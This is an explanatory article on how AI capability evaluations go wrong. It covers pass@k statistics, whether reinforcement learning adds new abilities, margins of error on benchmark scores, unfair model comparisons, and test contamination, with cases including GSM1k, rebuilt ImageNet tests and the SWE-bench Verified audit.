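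This is a useful way to separate unwillingness from inability, but the test can overstate an erratic model's ability. Suppose a model is adding but makes random slips on long sums. When the evaluator rewords a sum, the model may give a different wrong answer, fail the second check and count as not having tried. The evaluator would then discard the failures that show its weakness. Harding and Sharadin recommend deciding in advance how to test for trying, and being wary of ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Reporting both 60% and 86% would also help.

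If training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech under any prompt, most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One amendment in the philosophical literature requires that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, this could mean having a reasonable probability of producing the text in question.

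Memorisation is harder to detect. A model that has memorised a question and its answer should fail when the numbers change, but it may pass if the evaluator only rewords the question slightly, and nobody knows how much rewording is enough to expose memorisation. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the right answer, so the second check can rarely be used. Behavioural tests also can't distinguish between two internal processes that always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may sometimes need to examine a model's internal computations as well.

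### Counting several attempts

The word "reliably" in this account needs a numerical definition, because even a program that picks tokens at random has some chance of producing any correct answer, and nobody would call it capable for that reason. Evaluators use two measures of success over repeated attempts: pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed.

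If a model has made $n$ attempts at a question and $c$ were correct, the evaluator can estimate both by imagining a random draw of $k$ of those attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. The first fraction is the share of draws that contain only wrong answers, and the second is the share that contain only right ones. The results for 3 correct answers in 10 attempts are as follows.

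| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3/10 | 30% | How often is a single answer right? |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21/252 | 91.7% | How often is at least one of five answers right? |
| pass^2 | 3/45 | 6.7% | How often are two answers both right? |

Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on five versions of a program and keep one that passes. A programmer who can't tell which version is correct gets little benefit from having a correct one among the five. Pass^k suits a company whose booking agent must handle the same request correctly every time. Researchers who study agent reliability use it alongside other measures.

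A simpler calculation would take 30% as the true success rate and give pass@5 as 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83.2%. Averaged over many batches of ten attempts, this method underestimates pass@k, while the formula above gives the correct value. Both estimates are very rough for a single question, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and so with a pass@5 from about 29% to over 99%. Evaluators get useful precision by averaging over many questions.

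The average score on single attempts (pass@1) does not show how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five independent attempts per question, the first model still scores 50% on both pass@5 (at least one attempt is correct) and pass^5 (all five are correct), while the second scores about 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

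### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

Whether to score a model on one attempt or many is central to a dispute about how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful outputs more likely. Scores on single attempts usually rise, which may mean that the model has gained an ability or that it has become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

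Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

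| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on single attempts but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues also tested an existing model that had been fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model had a higher success rate than its base model at every number of attempts.

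They conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested make models find known solutions more often without teaching them new ones. They have good evidence for the first half of this conclusion, but the claim that base models always do better with enough attempts is too strong, even on their own data. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three produced models that matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did so on MATH500. Most of these differences were about a point or less, so coverage probably stayed about the same.

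Part of the gain on single attempts may also come from learning to present answers properly, which raises a trained model's score even if its mathematics is no better. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, to avoid teaching them through the prompt, and noticed that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers as a result.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

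A model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes get the right answer by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates pass@k for base models, and counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Under this rule, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The base model could not have memorised the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training data ended.

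The training rewards only the final answer, but Wen and colleagues prove that it also improves reasoning on the training problems, on average, if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the others get it 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 26%. Attempts with sound reasoning succeed more often than that, so training makes them more common. But 31% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and training rewards those too.

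The experiment has weaknesses. An 8-billion-weight model checked the reasoning in each attempt several times, and the researchers checked only some of its verdicts by hand. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, a set with many physics problems, and little on two easier sets. Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky guesses by checking their base model's solutions to six of the hardest AIME 2024 problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six. They saw the same overall pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. Lucky guesses probably explain some but not all of the base models' success with many attempts.

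#### Many small steps

Greater reliability can itself make new tasks feasible. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7⁵ = 16.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, including one based on knitting instructions. They trained small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight after training. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

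Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, because they define incapability as failure despite exhaustive sampling. But their 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and would almost certainly solve it in 10,000. The trained model can do something new for a user who will make only ten attempts, but a developer who wants to know what further training could bring out could argue that the base model already had the ability. The two sides partly disagree about how many attempts a capability claim should allow.

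Some of the disagreement is about facts, especially whether training teaches models to combine skills:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Trained models succeeded with more numbers than in training and with expressions of unfamiliar structure.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems with two linked parts and tested them on three. A 4-billion-weight model averaged 69% correct, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. These are average scores, so they don't reveal what the models could have done with many attempts.
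- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy was near zero in most settings that needed a new strategy.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had seen two-part examples beforehand. Without them, it gained nothing, although it had the separate skills.

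*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In a study that controlled all stages of training, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within the model's reach. The model has little to learn from problems that are too easy, and it gets no reward on problems it never solves.

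Most of this evidence comes from small open models and fairly short training runs. It gives good reason not to assume that a higher single-attempt score means a new ability, but it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach the much larger models that developers train now. Yue and colleagues expected that larger-scale training or better exploration might teach models more.

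### The margin of error around a score

The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test, however many attempts the evaluator chooses. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) tests 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). It shows that benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) and generalised accuracy (on all similar questions) need different margins of error.

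Suppose a model has probability $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly, and its average over the population is $p$. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result on a random question has two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{within questions}}$$

Between-question variance is large when some questions are much harder for a model than others. Within-question variance is large when the model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In the invented example of two models that each score 50%, the first model's variance is all between questions and the second's is all within them.

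NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, reports that the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across attempts, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A developer might therefore look for a type of table that causes errors. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts would be more likely to help with the logic task, provided the right answer is the most common one.

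Consider a model that scores 80% on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, with one attempt at each. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{198}}\approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 74.4% to 85.6%. This is a valid margin for generalised accuracy if the questions are like a random sample from the wider population. For benchmark accuracy it is too wide, because the 198 questions are fixed and only the model's inconsistency matters.

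Repeated attempts at each question can shrink the margin of error for benchmark accuracy towards zero, but not the margin for generalised accuracy. Suppose the total variance of 0.16 consists of 0.12 between questions and 0.04 within them. With $n$ questions and $m$ attempts at each, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.04/(nm)}$ for benchmark accuracy and $\sqrt{(0.12+0.04/m)/n}$ for generalised accuracy.

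| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| No limit | 0 | ±4.8 points |

Extra attempts can determine benchmark accuracy almost exactly. To make generalised accuracy much more precise, the evaluator needs more questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend an alternative, generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version is

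$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j-b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. The equation resembles item response theory, but the statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, which stands for the wider population of questions. "Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed abilities and random difficulties.

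In the NIST tests, these models gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as the bell curve, which evaluators can partly check. The method also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

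### Errors in comparing models

Evaluators often compare models unfairly, for example by comparing one model's best result from several attempts with another's single attempt, or by giving only one of them a calculator. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can also be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. To compare capabilities, they would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, while excluding prompts that give the answer away. A buyer who has to use one fixed prompt has a different aim and should test both models with that prompt.

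If evaluators choose conditions separately for each model, they need to spend similar effort on each. A developer who spends weeks improving the prompt for a new model and runs the old one with its default settings will measure the difference in effort as well as the difference in ability. Scores also depend on the mix of test items. Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that finds a reward in half of 100 navigation trials. If evaluators add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent and it succeeds in all of them, its score rises to 95% even though it is no better at navigating.

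Stopping elicitation too early is especially risky when an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous ability. Zero successes in 128 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A model with a success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once if a user makes 1,000. These figures apply only to the prompt that the evaluator used, and a better prompt or a little fine-tuning could raise the success rate. An evaluator who finds no success should report the prompts, tools, attempts and fine-tuning tried, and conclude only that this amount of effort did not elicit the ability.

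A more routine error is to conclude from a small gap between scores that one model is better. Suppose one model answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly (80%) and another answers 164 (83%). If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7.7 points, so a 3-point gap would be weak evidence that the second model is better. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

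Two models can differ in accuracy even when their confidence intervals overlap. Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them on the questions that only one of them got right. If the second model got 18 of these right and the first got 12, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 36% of the time between equally good models. If they differed on only six questions and the second model got all six right, the probability would be about 3%. The scores are 80% and 83% in both cases, so an evaluator needs the results for each question to distinguish the two cases.

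## Checking whether the score comes from exposure to the test

A score can have a narrow margin of error and still be too high. If the company had fine-tuned its addition model on the sums it later used as a test, repeating the test would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

Exposure to a test takes several forms, all of them different from fitting noise in the training data, which is an older worry.

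| Mechanism | Example with the addition model | What happens on a fresh test of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting noise in the training data | The fine-tuning set contains mistyped sums, and the model learns the mistakes | No change, because the old test already included the harm |
| Tuning repeatedly against one test | Engineers try 200 versions on the same 100 sums and keep the best | The score falls |
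| Contamination | The 100 test sums are also in the fine-tuning set | The score falls |
| Practising the task | The model trains on thousands of other sums in the test's exact layout | The score holds |

Practice also improves performance on new questions, so an evaluator cannot detect it with a fresh test. Practice becomes a problem when the evaluator compares a model that has had it with one that has not.

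### A perfect fit to the training data can be harmless

A curve fitted to ten measurements, each with a small error, can't pass through every point if it has only five adjustable numbers. With ten, exactly one curve passes through them all, errors included, and it often swings wildly between them. With a thousand, countless curves pass through every point, and a fitting method that keeps the adjustable numbers small can produce a smooth one. The ten-number curve and the smooth curve both have zero training error, but their errors on an eleventh measurement may be very different.

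Something similar happens in neural networks. As the number of weights grows, the error on unseen data first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit every training example, then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also occurs in simple linear regression, and researchers still disagree about the explanation. One proposal is that only some of a large network's weights matter for its predictions on new data, so the network is simpler than its size suggests.

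The X-ray classifier's 99% on its training images is therefore not a fault in itself. If the classifier has learned some wrong labels, its 92% on unseen images already reflects the resulting errors.

### Repeated tuning and the rebuilt image tests

Repeated tuning inflates a score more when the test is small. If 200 versions of the addition model each have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently, the best score on a test of 100 sums will typically be about 97%. On a test of 10,000 sums, it would be only about 91%. Real versions of a model share many of their mistakes, which reduces the inflation.

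Image classification once seemed the field where this would do the most harm, because researchers had competed for almost ten years on the same public test images from CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test for each by repeating the original procedure. They took pictures from the same sources, chose ImageNet photographs uploaded in the same period as the originals, and gave the labellers the original instructions. The new tests had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

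Every model did worse. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
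| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test and $S'$ the new one, let $D$ and $D'$ be the wider populations of images behind them, and let $L$ be a model's error rate on each. Then

$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_D-L_S)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_D)}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{D'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

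Chance cannot account for the 11-point drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about 1 point. The other two parts are impossible to separate for a single model, but comparing many models gives some evidence. The ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against tuning as the cause, because later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images and so should have lost the most.

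This is good evidence that a decade of progress was not confined to the old test images. It does not rule out overfitting that raised all the scores by about the same amount, since that would also have preserved the ranking. To check for that, researchers need a second random sample from the original source, and Recht and colleagues suggested looking at Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle competitors see their scores on one part of a test, while the final ranking depends on another part. Roelofs and several of the same researchers later compared scores on the two parts across many competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

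Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why reusing the test images so often did so little harm. Researchers may have made limited use of the test results, for instance by building only on models that clearly beat the previous best. The models may also have been so similar that researchers had few chances to pick one that happened to suit the test images. Neither reason necessarily applies to language models, whose developers can collect training data with a particular test in mind.

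### Telling harder questions from earlier exposure

If tuning did not cause the drop on ImageNet, the new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues showed how easily the choice of images can change a test's difficulty. They asked at least ten online workers per image whether it belonged to its class, used the answers to choose three test sets from one pool, and reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels. Compared with their accuracy on the original test set, models averaged 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on a set chosen to match the original images in how often workers selected them.

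Workers selected images in the matched set 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the original images, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder. It was harder for the models, and the experiment doesn't explain why, though it does show that a small choice in building a test can move scores by 14 points. Asking people would not necessarily have revealed the reason. On CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the models had no significant effect on average human accuracy.

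A better check is to give both tests to a reference model that cannot have seen the old one. If the reference model also does worse on the fresh test, the fresh questions are probably harder. Suppose a new model scores 88% on an old test and 80% on a fresh one, while a reference model, whose training data predate the old test, scores 70% and 65%. Subtracting the reference model's 5-point drop from the new model's 8-point drop leaves 3 points that may come from exposure.

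Simple subtraction is crude, because a stronger model should lose fewer points than a weaker one when questions become slightly harder. Under item response theory, with equally discriminating questions, the same increase in difficulty lowers both models' log-odds of success by the same amount. The reference model's log-odds fall by

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}-\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx0.23$$

The same fall would take the new model from 88% to about 85.4%, so exposure could account for 5.4 points rather than 3. All four scores have margins of error, and it would take thousands of questions to establish a difference this small. The reference model also has to be good enough for its score to fall, since we can learn little about the difficulty of the two tests from a model that fails almost every question on both.

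### Rebuilding a school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the fresh-test method to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Human writers looked at three GSM8K examples at a time and wrote new problems with a specified number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. After this and later checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained, and they became a new test called GSM1k.

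The researchers tested whether the two sets were alike in three ways:

- They showed people five problems, four old and one new, and paid them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes with each set. These people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test may even be slightly easier.
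- They ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data predate GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets.

The last check is the most relevant to language models, but both reference models are weak by later standards, so their scores may have been too low to drop much.

The largest drops were about 8 points. Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024, including the strongest GPT, Claude and Gemini models, did about as well on both sets. For a model that scores around 80%, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 3 points, so the largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but many smaller ones could be.

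A model could overfit and still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either came from more careful developers or were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They favour the second explanation because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

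#### Contamination explains only part of the drop

Models tend to give a higher probability to text they saw in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability each model gave to the GSM8K test problems, averaged over characters, and compared this with the model's drop in score on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Memorisation of the test probably contributed to the drops, but some models did not fit the pattern.

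Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops, yet it gave the old problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about correct solutions to GSM8K reached Math-Shepherd through this second model, which could inflate its score without direct copies of the test. The Llemma models gave the old problems a high probability but showed almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data and reported finding a few GSM8K problems in it, so contamination does not always inflate a score noticeably.

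### Practising the task without seeing the questions

Another possible cause, mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, is that developers collect training data similar to a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt study this practice directly in *Training on the Test Task* (2024). They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and count milder forms as part of it, such as choosing the pretraining data that give the best benchmark results.

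They compared 56 base models, which had not gone through a separate fine-tuning stage, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The two tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Because models that use more computing in pretraining usually score higher, they fitted an equation that takes this into account:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ marks the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of a guess. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining around then.

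The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining lead was small and not statistically significant on either test.

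The researchers also tried to produce the newer models' lead artificially. They fine-tuned a group of older models on the practice material and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models gained an advantage slightly larger than the newer models' lead. This advantage disappeared after both groups received further practice.

A third experiment helps separate practice from memorised questions. On two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), the newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, which does not ask the model to pick a lettered option. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, the newer models did have an advantage. They had probably become better at multiple-choice tests in general, because if they had merely memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in the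 usual format too.

#### What equal preparation does to a comparison

Practice produces a real skill for a customer who will use the model as it is sold. If they want help with school mathematics, they have no reason to care where the newer models' extra 19 points came from. Scores after equal preparation are more informative for a developer deciding which base model to train further, or for a researcher asking whether better pretraining methods explain the gain.

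Models trained with more compute still scored higher after this much fine-tuning, so it seems not to have wiped out genuine differences between them. The practical limits are more serious. The evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the model, enough suitable practice material, and money for the extra training. If a developer has trained a model on private data that nobody else can match, equal preparation may be impossible.

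Hardt, a co-author of the study, announced his book on benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In it, he argues more broadly that a benchmark's main scientific result is its ranking of models, because rankings tend to hold on new datasets while accuracies do not. As evidence, he describes ImageNot, a deliberately noisy collection of web images that has little in common with ImageNet except its size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

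Hardt thinks this stability has broken down for language models. One cause is that models are unequally prepared for the tests. Another is that many tasks are combined in one ranking, where adding some weak models can change the order of the strongest. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that even benchmarks for similar skills rank the same models in contradictory ways, and recommends equal fine-tuning as a default step. Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarises his view that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

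His case for rankings is convincing for research on methods, but a hospital also needs to know whether the best available classifier is right 92% of the time or 75%.

### Looking for memorised answers

Developers can search for contamination directly, because they have the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. Checking for paraphrases matters because a paraphrased question can give away an answer as well as an exact copy can. But the researchers left reference answers out of the comparison, so they could have missed a training text that contained only an answer. They also searched only the new training tasks, not the pretraining text of the model they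 were meant to train.

Outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's output. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that was widely used to compare coding models. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests. The original repair, which the benchmark uses as its reference solution, is public.

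OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way. One task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

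OpenAI audited only the hard tasks, and those 82 make up 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible for a model with no prior exposure to the test, the highest score such a model could get would be about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, which would leave little room for real improvement.

Some models seemed to have been exposed to the test beforehand. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

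OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns to see what they had memorised. GPT-5 had access to the reference solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

- GPT-5.2, given a task's number and part of its description, reproduced the repair. The description mentioned a missing username, but the model also included the condition about a missing password, which would have been hard to guess.
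- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code.

These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. They do not show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks were memorised or how the models scored without them. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software work is therefore plausible but not fully demonstrated. The faulty tests are reason enough to distrust small differences between leading models, and the research group Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

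OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks and engineers separately found 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

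A score of 80% is surprisingly high if 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass, but by the engineers' count this was the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Roughly 25% of the benchmark has faults that should make success harder. The best model must have passed some of these tasks, perhaps because it worked out from the surrounding code what would pass the tests, or because it had seen the solutions.

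### Dated, private and withheld questions

The simplest protection is to use questions newer than the model's training data, as Wen and colleagues did with the 2025 AIME problems. This works for only a short time, because the next model's training data may include them. The evaluator also needs to know when the training data end, including the data for later fine-tuning. A lower score on this year's competition may mean only that the problems are harder than last year's, and a reference model can also help check for this.

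Keeping questions private protects a test for longer, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by committing to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if leading open models reached 95% on it. They could not keep the problems completely secret, because testing a commercial model means sending it the questions. They thought developers were unlikely to train on these, but held back some extra problems in case of a leak.

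In July 2026, NIST announced a larger scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute original datasets, and developers can volunteer models for testing on data they never see. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and are for models that handle both images and text. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and warns against using results on the first few datasets to predict performance in all real uses. Withholding the data should prevent contamination, but developers who know that a test covers genomics can still train their models on other genomics questions.

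#### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examine how benchmarks become saturated, meaning that they can no longer separate the best models. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the highest score, $s_1$, with the fifth highest, $s_5$, and calculated

$$\text{saturation}=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}}$$

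where $n$ is the number of questions. A value near 1 means that the gap between the models is small compared with its uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not a lasting defence.

This is weak evidence about privacy, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also different from contamination. If five models master a skill, they will all score close to 100% on a good test of it, even if no questions have leaked. A private test that saturates may have measured the skill correctly, and its scores may be more trustworthy than those of a public test that saturated at the same time.

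The count of 29 depends heavily on a choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt n$ so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. If the top five models on a 500-question test range from 77% to 81%, their formula gives a saturation of 0.90, while dividing by $n$ would give 0.09. They checked this choice and found that it kept the benchmarks in a fairly similar order but left only 18% of them in the same one of five saturation bands. The formula also partly builds in their finding that longer tests saturate less, because a larger $n$ lowers the saturation for any given gap between models.

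Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. They advise benchmark designers to use more questions, replace them regularly and decide in advance when to retire a test.

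One way to replace test questions is to keep collecting examples that current models get wrong, so that the test becomes harder as models improve. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group reports a proof that progress under this approach can stall after a few rounds. Any new batch of questions may also differ in difficulty from the last, so evaluators need to keep some older models available and run them on each batch before comparing scores across years.

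## Testing generalisation beyond the training data

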